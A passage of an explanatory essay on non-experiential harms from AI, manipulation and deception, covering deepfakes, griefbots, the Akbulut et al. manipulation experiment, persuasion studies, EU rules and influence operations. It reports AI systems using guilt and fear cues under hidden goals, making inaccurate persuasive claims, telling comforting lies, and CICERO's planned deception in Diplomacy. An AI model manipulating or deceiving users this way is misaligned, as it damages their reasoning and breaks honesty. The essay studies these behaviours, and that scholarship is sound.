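| A sexual deepfake (a realistic fake image) that its subject never learns of | Loss of control over her own image | Someone acting for her, or she herself if she finds out |
| A comforting lie that helps | Disrespect for someone who asked for the truth | The person who heard the lie |
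| A chatbot that imitates a dead person without consent | Violated consent | Someone who represents the dead person's wishes |

**Failed manipulation.** El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative output by its likely effect on a person's decision-making, so the chatbot's plea can count even though it didn't work. But it did no process harm as they describe it, because it never bypassed the woman's reasoning, which leaves only the disrespect. The risk that the same line will work on other users is a good reason for a regulator to care, but that is a concern about outcomes and doesn't explain why *she* has a complaint. Attempted fraud is a useful comparison, because most people think a swindler wrongs his target even if she sees through him, and the law punishes him for trying. Her complaint is still small, and it is weaker if the company neither designed the plea nor knew about it.

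**The undiscovered deepfake.** A man uses an app to turn a colleague's holiday photo into a sexual image, looks at it and deletes it. Nobody else sees it, she never finds out, and he treats her no differently. Classical utilitarians would find no harm here because they count only experiences. The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* contrasts their view with that of the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought an unfulfilled desire could harm someone who never learned it was unfulfilled. If Hare is right, the colleague is worse off because she would not have wanted the image made, and step 2 fails.

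But counting desires would class too many people as harmed. The same source notes that a religious person offended by what others do in private would count as harmed on both views. To distinguish his case from that of the woman in the sexual images, we have to ask which desires give a person a claim on others. She has a claim over sexual images of herself, but he has no claim over his neighbours' private lives. That is a judgement about rights, so comparing outcomes gives the right answer only after someone has identified the wrong.

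Philosophers discuss a similar puzzle about trespass, in which a stranger lets himself into your house while you are at work, naps in your bed and leaves no trace. Healey argues in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis* that an interest helps explain a wrong only if appealing to it shows how the act will, or at least can, make the person's life go worse. On this view, merely postulating that you have an interest in such acts being wrong explains nothing.

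One explanation of why the deepfake is wrong rests on the word "can". Sexual deepfakes can wreck careers and marriages, so everyone has reason to want control over such images of themselves, and the man overrode his colleague's control even though nothing came of it. On this explanation her complaint is real, but it depends on what acts of this kind tend to cause. Comparing outcomes would then miss the wrong in a single case but could still justify the general rule against it. The explanation is incomplete if she would have a complaint even when such images could never leak or affect anyone's behaviour. Many people would say she would, because he made a decision about her that was hers to make.

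She can't complain until she knows about it, so in practice the complaint depends on someone else, such as a friend who finds the file or an authority that investigates the app.

**The comforting lie.** A man whose dog has died asks an AI assistant whether calling the vet a day earlier would have saved it. He has pasted in the vet's notes, which suggest that it would have. The assistant tells him that nobody could have done anything, and he sleeps properly for the first time in a week.

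His complaint is that he asked a serious question and got an answer chosen to manage his feelings. This may not be manipulation as El-Sayed and colleagues define it, because their definition requires likely damage to a person's decision-making, and he has no decision left to make about this dog. If he gets another one, however, he may again wait too long, and helpful lies often look harmless because nobody checks for later effects like this. If we assume he will never own another pet, the complaint is fairly weak, and the comfort may well outweigh it. He could also have waived the complaint by asking for reassurance instead of facts. This case gives step 3 the least support of the four.

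**Imitating the dead.** A woman feeds her late father's messages into an app. The chatbot tells her, in his style, that he forgave her for moving abroad, and she feels much better. Her father never said this, and he had told friends that he would hate anyone to imitate him.

Nothing can harm her father now if only experiences count. But if interests count, what people do in his name could harm the man he was while alive, because he cared about it. This doesn't require the present to change the past. A scholar who spends her life on a dictionary fails in her aim if the only copy burns the day after her funeral, even though she never knows. But it is hard to say when she is worse off, or to put a number on how much, as the formulas for measuring harm require.

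Treating the case as a wrong avoids that problem. Most people think that breaking a promise to a dying man wrongs him, without first calculating his loss. Similarly, the father's complaint would be that his daughter and the company used his voice after he had refused. His complaint would be much weaker if he had never mentioned the subject, since people read dead relatives' letters all the time. Even then, a chatbot, unlike a letter, attributes new statements to him.

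It is harder to say who should speak for him. Someone he chose while alive would be a better choice than his next of kin, who made the chatbot and could waive the complaint against herself. His other relatives may have complaints separate from his, for instance if the chatbot invents family secrets.

### Exploitation and domination

Exploitation and domination don't require a measurable loss either. El-Sayed and colleagues describe exploitation as unjustly taking advantage of someone's circumstances, with the aim of gaining from them rather than making them worse off. A company might notice that a lonely widower depends on his companion app and charge him three times the usual price. He is still better off than he would be without the app. He is worse off only compared with paying a fair price, and to set that price we must already have decided what would be unfair.

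Domination means holding unchecked power over someone, even if one never uses it. The company can change the companion's personality or delete it at any time without the widower's consent. He may never suffer for this, but he depends on the company's goodwill. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, treat exploitation and domination as moral failures in their own right, along with coercion, deception and unjustified paternalism. They complain that work on AI ethics often groups all such problems under fairness and bias, which makes it harder to say what went wrong.

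### Should these count as harms?

Critics can accept all of these complaints and still object to the word "harm", which normally implies that someone needs help or compensation. If it also covers a guilt trip that made a user laugh, we learn little about how people are doing by counting harms. Using the word this broadly can also hide trade-offs. An app that reminds people to take their blood-pressure tablets might prevent more strokes if it exaggerated the danger of missing a dose. If the exaggeration and the strokes are both simply listed as harms, the developer still doesn't know how to weigh one against the other.

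Defenders reply that law and ordinary morality already treat some of these acts as injuries. In English law, for example, a landowner can sue a trespasser who did no damage. *Beyond the Harm Principle* goes further and argues that liberals should abandon the idea that the state may prohibit only harm. It proposes instead a principle of individual sovereignty, which protects each person's independence.

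The European Union's ban on AI "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of real people, is a recent legal example. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) traces the ban to outrage over non-consensual nudes made with Elon Musk's chatbot Grok. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit or intimate content. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

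The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the limits of the ban on non-consensual material:

- It covers realistic images, video, audio and similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexual activity, without their explicit consent to its creation. Cartoonish depictions and nudes of nobody identifiable fall outside it.
- Companies may not supply a system intended for this purpose. Nor may they supply one that foreseeably and reproducibly produces such material if it lacks reasonable safeguards.
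- The ban on use applies only to those who use a system for the purpose of making such material.

These conditions do not require the person in the image to have suffered, or even to know that it exists. By contrast, the AI Act bans manipulative AI only where the system causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm" (*Prohibited AI Practices*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). That rule would allow the companion app's failed plea, while an app designed to make the colleague's deepfake would be illegal even if she never found out. The man may not be covered by the ban on use, because the Act's definition of a "deployer" leaves out people using AI for personal, non-professional activities, but other laws may still apply to him.

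The ban is good evidence that lawmakers regard missing consent as enough to prohibit a system, but weaker evidence that they disregard outcomes. The regulation's preamble mentions lasting psychological harm and abuse at scale as well as dignity, autonomy and private life. In the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's negotiators, gave a reason closer to disrespect, describing the apps' purpose as "humiliating, degrading and objectifying" people. Legislators may have wanted to prevent suffering and chosen consent as a test that courts can apply without measuring that suffering.

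The law also partly solves the problem of who can complain, because organisations as well as individuals can take a case to the authorities. A campaign group could therefore act against an app whose victims don't know about it. Enforcement has barely begun. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported the day after the ban took effect that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. The Commission has asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they are doing to stop such apps from spreading.

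A law can prohibit a wrong without calling it a harm, so none of this shows that "harm" is the right word. Calling only the setbacks harms and the remaining cases wrongs is clearer, though both still count as moral harms. "Process harm" fits best when a system has impaired someone's thinking, and poorly when an attempt to do so has failed.

Separating the two also makes trade-offs easier to see. London and Heidari object to putting every part of a person's life on a single scale of value, as a utility function does, and argue that each person has a right to a basic minimum in each area of life. This would stop a developer from justifying a serious loss of freedom by a small gain in health, but it doesn't settle whether an exaggerated reminder to take a tablet breaches anyone's minimum. To address that, the developer could tell users at sign-up that the reminders exaggerate and let them choose.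 If they agree and the reminders still prevent strokes, most of the complaint disappears. If the reminders stop working once people know, the benefit depended on misleading users who had not agreed to it, and the developer has to defend that openly.

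## Manipulation

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason about a choice. Most philosophers place it between rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about where it begins. The disagreement affects what experiments on AI should measure and what laws should forbid.

### Persuasion, nudging, coercion and manipulation

Suppose a customer opens a chat with her phone company's AI assistant to cancel her contract, and the company wants to keep her. The assistant might:

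- tell her, correctly, that she will avoid a £60 exit fee if she waits three weeks
- list "pause my contract" above "cancel my contract"
- say that the company will delete all her stored photos unless she stays
- say that the young man who signed her up will lose his bonus if she goes.

Telling her about the fee is rational persuasion, because she can check the claim and decide how much it matters. Reordering the menu is a nudge, which changes how the options appear but leaves them all available at the same price. The threat to her photos is coercion. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) follows the philosopher Allen Wood in defining coercion as reducing a person's acceptable choices to one. She can still reason well, and she concludes that she should stay. The remark about the bonus is a guilt trip, which most people would call manipulation. It doesn't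 change her options, but it interferes with how she weighs them.

Nudges are the hardest cases to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, discusses a surgeon who says that an operation has a 90% survival rate, knowing that fewer patients would agree if they heard about a 10% death rate. Defenders of nudging point out that the surgeon has to describe the risk one way or the other. The entry replies with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into each other, but this doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. So a nudge needs a better defence than that some influence was inevitable. The phone menu has a better defence, since the customer can see both options and quickly choose the lower one.

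### Four tests and their counterexamples

One popular test for manipulation is covertness. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This fits framing effects and subliminal messages, but not guilt trips or nagging, which are hard to miss. The woman who laughed at her companion app's plea of loneliness knew what the plea was for. Carroll and colleagues defend covertness by arguing that an influence people notice is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. But the woman noticed the plea, rejected it and closed the app, so nobody coerced her.

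Under a second test, an influence is manipulative if it bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers little beyond hypnosis and an imaginary, all-powerful form of subliminal advertising. The phone customer does think about the young man's bonus, so the guilt trip would not count as manipulation. If the test instead covers every non-rational influence, it rules out too much, including graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview.

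On a third view, manipulation tricks someone into a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, unwarranted guilt or a fixation on something trivial. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account but rejects it. Emotional blackmail is a problem for this view. If a man tells his partner that he will sulk all weekend if she visits her sister, and he means it, then her belief is true and her reluctance makes sense. The philosopher Robert Noggle replies that such pressure works by making people act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. But the partner might sensibly judge that the visit isn't worth a miserable weekend.

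Michael Klenk focuses instead on the influencer, arguing that manipulators are careless about whether their methods show people any real reason to do what the manipulator wants. This describes the phone assistant well if it mentions the bonus only to keep customers. But carelessness alone isn't enough to make something manipulation. Suppose a weather app sends storm warnings only because they get people to open it, and its makers don't care whether users have good reason to look. If the warnings are accurate, users who bring in the washing have still reasoned well.

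Shlomo Cohen concludes that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions defines manipulation, and that influences are manipulative to varying degrees. A definition based on weakened reasoning still works for most of these cases. Guilt and self-doubt can make someone reason worse without stopping her from reasoning, while a graphic warning about a real danger may help her take it seriously. The definition works least well for the sulking partner, whose victim reasons clearly about bad options. That case may be closer to coercion.

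### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Many accounts of manipulation require intention, and it is unclear whether AI systems have intentions. Carroll and colleagues separate four dimensions of manipulation that definitions tend to combine. The phone assistant example shows how each would apply.

A system has an incentive to manipulate people if doing so would raise its reward in training. If a company trains its assistant on how many customers stay, the assistant can raise its reward by making customers feel guilty about leaving, even if nobody at the company wants this. The assistant can also learn to use guilt trips by imitating the human writing it was trained on, where they are common.

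On their definition, a system has intent, even without a mind, if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. One way to check is to change the circumstances and see whether the influence persists. For example, the customer might say that she signed up online, so no employee stands to lose a bonus. If the assistant then found another way to make her feel bad instead of dropping the subject, that would be evidence of planning.

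Covertness is how unaware a person is of the ways the system is trying to change her. The customer can see the remark about the bonus, but she probably doesn't know that training favoured such remarks because they worked on other people. Whether the remark harms her depends on the baseline, as it did for the saver.

Carroll and colleagues find problems with using any of the four in a definition. An incentive isn't necessary, since an untrained system could in principle produce a manipulative message by chance. It isn't sufficient either, because systems don't always learn what their training rewards. Intent is hard to measure, but a definition that leaves it out would count a system as a manipulator if it tried a guilt trip once while exploring at random.

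The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to treat systems that lack intentions. We could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, keep it and deny that such systems manipulate, or say that they manipulate only in a looser sense. We could also look for carelessness, either in how the system operates or in the designers who failed to prevent it. Marcia Baron argues that requiring full intent is too strict even for human beings, and that it is enough to want a result and be reckless about how to get it.

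For the customer, it makes the most sense to define manipulation without requiring intent, because the guilt trip weakens her reasoning just as much whether or not anything planned it. To exclude flukes, we can require that the system produces such messages repeatedly because they work, which a system without intentions can do. Intent still matters for predicting whether the behaviour will continue when circumstances change, and the company's carelessness matters for deciding how much it is to blame.

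### An experiment with 10,101 people

The most direct evidence comes from *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), in which a team mostly at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model. With 10,101 participants, the team ran nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the United Kingdom, the United States and India).

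Participants first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. They said how far they supported a policy, how they would divide a sum of money between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two food supplements they preferred. The team then assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

- In explicit steering, they talked to a chatbot with a hidden goal of moving them towards one option and instructions to use particular manipulative cues.
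- In non-explicit steering, the chatbot had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to use the cues. Its instructions told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.
- In the control condition, they turned over static cards with arguments slanted towards one option, and talked to no AI.

Afterwards, participants gave their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or staking part of their bonus. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, as participants learned at the end.

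A second language model searched the public policy conversations for eight cues that the chatbot was trying to manipulate the person: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning another group, casting doubt on the person's surroundings, casting doubt on the person's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. A hidden goal was therefore enough to produce some manipulative responses, even when the model was forbidden to deceive.

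The table gives the share of participants whose views moved the way the chatbot or cards were meant to move them, calculated from the counts Akbulut and colleagues report. "Switched" means people who began on the other side crossed the midpoint. "Strengthened" means people who were neutral or already agreed moved at least half of the remaining distance to full agreement.

| Subject | Change of view | Static cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
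|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Switched | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Public policy | Strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance | Switched | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance | Strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health | Switched | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health | Strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |

The chatbot had its largest effects in finance, where it also changed what people did. About 60% of those who talked to it staked some of their bonus on their chosen investments, compared with 52% of those who saw cards. In public policy, about 40% signed the petition after talking to it, compared with 34% after seeing the cards. The team found no reliable effect on donations, requests to see a financial or health adviser, or willingness to give up part of the bonus for a supplement.

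Surprisingly, in the health domain, people who already leaned towards a supplement were less likely to strengthen that preference after talking to the non-explicitly steered chatbot than after reading the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards may have been unusually convincing because they looked like reviews from other users, and that the model's built-in caution about medical subjects may have made it dull. Participants did find it repetitive, and they rated its knowledge at 2.78 out of 5, compared with 4.06 in finance and 4.32 in public policy. The result may therefore be due more to good cards and a poor chatbot than to people's resistance to manipulation on health.

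Results in India also differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In public policy and health, Indian participants strengthened their views less often but were more willing to act on them.

### More manipulative cues, but not always more success

In public policy, explicit steering more than tripled the rate of manipulative cues but made almost no difference to how many people changed their minds. It clearly outperformed non-explicit steering on three of the twelve measures of belief and behaviour across the three subjects: strengthened views in finance, and both strengthened and switched preferences in health. Counting manipulative cues is therefore an unreliable way to predict whether manipulation will succeed.

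People changed their views less in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more where it maligned a group or cast doubt on their surroundings. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct for the number of correlations they tested. The chatbot may also have appealed to fear or guilt because people were already resisting, so these appeals may not have caused the resistance.

The counts are uncertain. The model that searched for cues was 95% accurate on clear examples but 57% accurate on harder ones. When experts labelled a small number of hard cases, their agreement with the model was weak (0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and their agreement with lay people was slightly worse than chance. Some of this is probably measurement error, but people also disagree about what counts as manipulation, which a better detector won't resolve.

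A larger weakness is that the control group read cards, which can't answer questions as an honest chatbot can. Slanting the cards was a good choice because it meant that every group got a one-sided case. But some of the chatbot's advantage in finance may have come from explaining the funds to people who didn't understand them, as Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge. They call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it can't separate persuasion from manipulation. A change of view also doesn't have to be harmful, since some participants talked to a chatbot that argued for the safer fund.

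Comparing the two steered chatbots comes closer to isolating the effect of manipulation, but both hid their goal, so neither was honest. The study also needed a chatbot that argued openly for one side without the cues, and another that only helped people decide. Adding these would let researchers separate the effects of conversation, a hidden goal and manipulative cues. The team did test a helpful assistant, but only in simulated conversations, where 1.9% of its responses contained cues.

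*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, presents it as the first validated toolkit for measuring such manipulation "in the real world". In the same paragraph, King warns that behaviour in a controlled lab setting doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it, which is a better guide to what the study shows than the claim about the real world.

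### Persuasion by facts

Much larger experiments on political persuasion suggest why the cues made so little difference to views on public policy. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. This is further reason to expect a chatbot to persuade people more than static cards do, even if it manipulates nobody. When the team recontacted participants in one study a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

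The team gave the models different persuasive strategies. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Appealing to people's moral values did worse than the simple instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point. Across all conditions, the number of checkable claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

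*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The models shifted support for candidates more than video advertisements typically do, mainly by using relevant facts and evidence rather than sophisticated psychological techniques. PsyPost reports that the effect fell by more than half when the researchers stopped the models from using facts.

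Many of the claims the models made were inaccurate. In the British experiments, when the team told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI built for maximum persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points and make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate. But the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, because when the team told one model to make things up, its accuracy fell further but it became no more persuasive.

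Both teams worked with volunteers, and Nature Asia notes that the voters knew the AI would try to persuade them. Outside an experiment, few people may want a long political argument with a chatbot. The models are also old by late-2026 standards. But the British team found that post-training, the adjustments developers make after initial training, could raise persuasiveness more than a large increase in model size could, so model size is a poor guide to the danger.

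### Is fact-heavy persuasion manipulation?

Under most of the tests, a model that changes people's minds with evidence isn't manipulating them. The voters knew what the model was doing, and it gave them something to reason about. Under the faulty-state test, it manipulates them only where its claims are false or misleading.

Klenk's test of indifference gives a different answer. In some of the British experiments, a second model predicted how much each of at least 12 possible replies would change the participant's mind, and the system sent the reply with the highest score. The process didn't check whether that reply gave the person a good reason. But the weather app was also indifferent and didn't harm its users, so the decision has to depend on what happened to the participants' reasoning.

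Rational persuasion requires evidence that the person can examine. When instructed to focus on information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and conversations in these experiments lasted nine minutes on average. Nobody can check claims at that rate. Listeners can't check everything a human expert tells them either, but they can usually rely on the expert to get most of it right and to have some reason for mentioning it other than persuading them. That reliance isn't justified for a model that selects claims for their persuasive effect and gets more than a third of them wrong.

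Persuasion isn't necessarily rational just because it includes facts. Researchers could test whether it is by giving participants a reliable fact-check of every claim after the conversation and measuring how much of their change of mind remains. Whatever remains is a good candidate for rational persuasion. Since invented claims didn't make the conversations more persuasive, a large part might remain.

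These findings also show a gap in the list of eight cues. Akbulut and colleagues include misrepresenting information in their definition of manipulation, but apart from false promises and false urgency, their cues mostly cover emotional and social pressure. A chatbot could overwhelm someone with dubious statistics without using any of the eight cues.

### Where rules draw the line

| Rule | What it covers | Harm required | State in late 2026 |
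|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5 of the EU's AI Act | Manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour and lead people to decisions they would not otherwise have made | Significant harm, either actual or reasonably likely | Binding since February 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | The most advanced models, where they could help to distort beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among important decision-makers | A risk on the scale of society | Voluntary, published in 2025 |
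| Google DeepMind's threshold | Models able to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes contexts | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Exploratory |

Article 5 covers techniques with either "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so it doesn't require anyone to have intended the distortion. That avoids most of the puzzle about systems without intentions. But the person must also have made a decision that she would not otherwise have made, which is another reason the ban doesn't cover the companion app's failed plea.

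The Code of Practice helps developers of general-purpose models show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must assess their most capable models for risks that include harmful manipulation. The Code's description of this risk covers persuasion as well as deception, so honest and dishonest influence can both qualify if the effects are large enough.

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced its manipulation threshold that September. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, still calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. A model that reaches it needs stronger security and a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable before outside release. Version 3.1 also added lower thresholds for significant but less severe harm from some other risks, including biological and chemical weapons, but none for manipulation. The manipulation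 threshold deals with misuse, which the framework defines as "threat actors" using a model to cause harm. A phone company that trained its own assistant to keep customers would not fit that description well.

Probably none of the three rules would cover the phone customer. If the remark about the bonus works, she pays for another year of a service she doesn't want, which is a real loss but hardly a significant harm under Article 5. EU consumer law suits her case better, because it prohibits misleading and aggressive sales practices without requiring serious damage.

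A high bar makes sense in a law that bans products, because almost any useful assistant influences people. The case for a lower bar is stronger in testing. Akbulut and colleagues chose one partly because it would be unethical to inflict serious harm on participants, and partly because small individual harms can add up. They also point out that before release, a developer can reliably observe what a model does but not what will happen to its users. Regulators could use the same approach and require companies to report how often their assistants use manipulative cues when given an ordinary commercial goal, such as keeping a customer. Because people agree so poorly on the hard cases, the report should count only clear ones. It should also cover the accuracy of the assistant's claims, since companies could otherwise meet the standard by replacing guilt trips with inaccurate statistics.

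## Deception by and through AI

An AI system can leave someone with a false belief without deceiving him. Suppose a man who uses a wheelchair asks a booking assistant whether a hotel has a step-free entrance. There are three steps at the door, as photos on a public review site show, but the assistant gives him the opposite impression. This could happen in four ways:

- Error: it relies on an out-of-date page of the hotel's website and says yes.
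- Bullshit: it has no information about the entrance, and says yes because confident answers tend to please users.
- Misleading truth: it says, correctly, that the hotel has a lift and two accessible rooms, and doesn't mention the steps.
- Deception: it has a record of the steps, but says yes because its training rewarded completed bookings and that answer brings them in.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt uses "bullshit" to mean talk that is indifferent to the truth, unlike lying, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to hide it. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) applies the idea to language models. Training on human ratings rewards them for seeming sincere more than for matching the evidence, and DeVilling calls the result structural indifference, not deception. To tell error from bullshit, a tester could remove the hotel's page and see whether the assistant still says yes.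 Misleading truth overlaps with the other three because the label describes the words and not how they were produced. The assistant may have left out the steps by chance or because mentioning them reduces bookings.

### Does deception need intent?

On the traditional definition, a deceiver intends someone to believe something that the deceiver thinks is false. As with manipulation, this definition is hard to apply to systems that may have no beliefs or intentions.

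*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as a pattern of behaviour. An AI system deceives when it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth, such as winning a game or pleasing a user. Accidental falsehoods don't count. The paper's main example is CICERO, which Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy*. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, promised to defend England there, and then told Germany that it was ready to attack. CICERO had already planned the invasion when it made the promise, so a change of plan can't explain the falsehood.

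Another of Park and colleagues' examples is weaker. After a ten-minute outage, CICERO told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. They attribute this excuse to a goal of winning through trust, but a system trained on human players' messages might produce such an excuse whether or not it helped.

Developers train nearly all commercial models partly for something other than truth. In practice, then, whether a model meets the definition depends on how regularly it causes false beliefs and whether those beliefs help bring about the rewarded outcome. A booking assistant that guesses could count as deceptive, although DeVilling would call it indifferent. The distinction between deception and indifference still matters for the remedy, because rewarding a model for admitting ignorance might fix guessing but wouldn't help with a system that has the right answer on record and gives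 the wrong one.

A later survey with the same title, *AI Deception* (2025), draws on research on animal signals to describe deception as securing outcomes that benefit the deceiver. It is unclear what could benefit a booking assistant, unless we count the outcomes its training rewards.

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines deception without requiring intent or falsehood. On this account, a statement is deceptive if it tends to move a listener's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which she has seen all the relevant publicly available information and has had enough time to think. Suppose a voter thinks it 70% likely that a plan will raise her taxes, and would settle on 80% after reading everything. A message that moves her to 78% isn't deceptive, because it brings her closer to her considered view. Messages that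 move her to 60% or 95% are deceptive, because they leave her 20 or 15 points from that view instead of 10.

Tarsney chose this standard to avoid paternalism. If deception meant only leading people away from justified beliefs, a system that hid evidence of vaccine side effects so that people rightly concluded that vaccines are generally safe would not count as deceptive. The disadvantage of Tarsney's standard is that telling the truth can count as deception. If a man would still think that NASA faked the moon landings after studying all the evidence, a chatbot that talks him out of it counts as deceiving him.

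| Assistant's reply | Traditional definition | Park and colleagues | Tarsney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says yes because of an old web page | Not deceptive | Not deceptive | Deceptive |
| Says yes without any information | Not deceptive | Deceptive if such guesses regularly mislead people and training rewarded them | Deceptive |
| Mentions the lift but not the steps | Deceptive only if the system intends to mislead | Deceptive if part of a similar pattern | Deceptive |
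| Says yes despite a record of the steps | Deceptive only if the system has beliefs and intentions | Deceptive | Deceptive |

In *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception*, on the Blog of the APA, Judith Simon defends dropping intent as a requirement for deception by comparing deception with discrimination. A hiring test can discriminate by disadvantaging one group, whatever the employer intended, and intent is hard to prove in court. Simon accepts that this blurs the line between deceiving someone and making a mistake, but thinks making developers answer for the harm justifies it. American employers can defend such a test by showing that the job requires it. Courts could limit the problem Simon concedes by allowing a similar defense for developers who show that they took reasonable care to prevent falsehoods.

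Park and colleagues' definition is the most useful for classifying cases, because it separates error from deception without anyone having to know what a machine believes. Tarsney's works better as a standard for products. Testers could measure people's beliefs before and after they use a system, and again after they have studied the question. Tarsney estimates, however, that this would take thousands of hours of human work per model.

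### Should AI meet a stricter standard than people?

Tarsney thinks AI could make deception more harmful than it usually is between people. People tolerate a good deal of mild deception from each other: a carmaker advertises its own safety award but not a rival's more credible one, and a lawyer professes confidence in a client's innocence. This does limited damage because listeners expect it and allow for it, and because speakers are rarely clever enough to ruin listeners just by choosing which truths to tell them. AI could weaken both protections. It can produce huge amounts of slanted material and may become better at it than any person. People may also come to trust it as blindly as Tarsney trusts navigation apps, which could easily send a driver past a particular billboard.

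But it is odd if a slanted leaflet breaks the rules when a model drafts it and not when a campaign worker writes the same words. Tarsney's best answers are that AI can produce far more messages and tailor them to each reader. Campaigns run by people can also reach millions, though, and tailoring made little difference in the British persuasion experiments. This favours rules based on how many people a message reaches, whoever wrote it. A stricter standard for AI is easier to justify for assistants, because people consult them expecting an impartial answer.

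Tarsney proposes labelling AI content with the model, the prompt and the unedited output, and having other AI systems add missing context, rather than banning slanted content. Honest companies could comply fairly easily, but covert operators have strong reasons not to.

### How far does the damage go?

Ryder (2026), in *A diagnostic hierarchy of epistemic betrayal in large language models*, also sets intent aside and ranks deceptive behaviour by how deeply it damages people's means of correcting false beliefs. Ryder defines epistemic betrayal by three elements: a misleading output, an available alternative that was more transparent, and a person who depends on the system for knowledge. The failures escalate from managing beliefs to managing justifications and then oversight.

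In the hotel example, if the assistant only says yes, the traveller can still look at the photos. If it adds that it has checked them, he has less reason to look. If it also logs the question as correctly answered, the company probably won't find the fault either.

The depth of a falsehood is a good guide to how long it will last, and considering depth leads us to check records and explanations that we would miss by testing individual statements. But depth doesn't measure severity, since a wrong insulin dose can kill a patient even if anybody could have looked up the right one.

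### Who is speaking

AI can mislead people about who is speaking, either by helping someone invent a person or by copying a real one. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two influence operations whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. One came from Iran and used seven invented journalists. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the operators used the chatbot to improve long articles about the US-Iran conflict and to write pitches to editors. Roughly a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) mentions "Ervin B. Hoskins", supposedly an American freelance writer, whose Instagram account was based in Iran.

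The same operators also generated social media comments in English and Persian, which got few likes, views or replies. The articles could have reached more people, since one of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but a follower count doesn't measure how many people read them.

Inventing a journalist is an old trick. OpenAI thought that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. Invented crowds are not new either, since governments used to pay people to write the fake posts and comments. Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes a Chinese operation, "Sneer Review", that used ChatGPT to write short comments and some of the posts those comments replied to.

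Cloned voices are closer to being new. Impressionists have always imitated famous people, but nobody could convincingly imitate an ordinary person's daughter asking for money. Park and colleagues cite press reports of criminals already mimicking a chief executive's voice in 2019 and relatives' voices by 2023. Since then, the main change has probably been how often this happens.

### What is speaking

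In April 2026, Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* described an email to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode. The sender, "Michael Chen", asked for comment on a Tennessee AI bill for a site called *The Wire by Acutus*. The sender offered only a written interview and used a generic email address, and searches found no reporter by that name connected with the site. Model Republic concluded that a bot had sent the request and that AI had generated the site's articles, some of which attacked critics of the AI industry.
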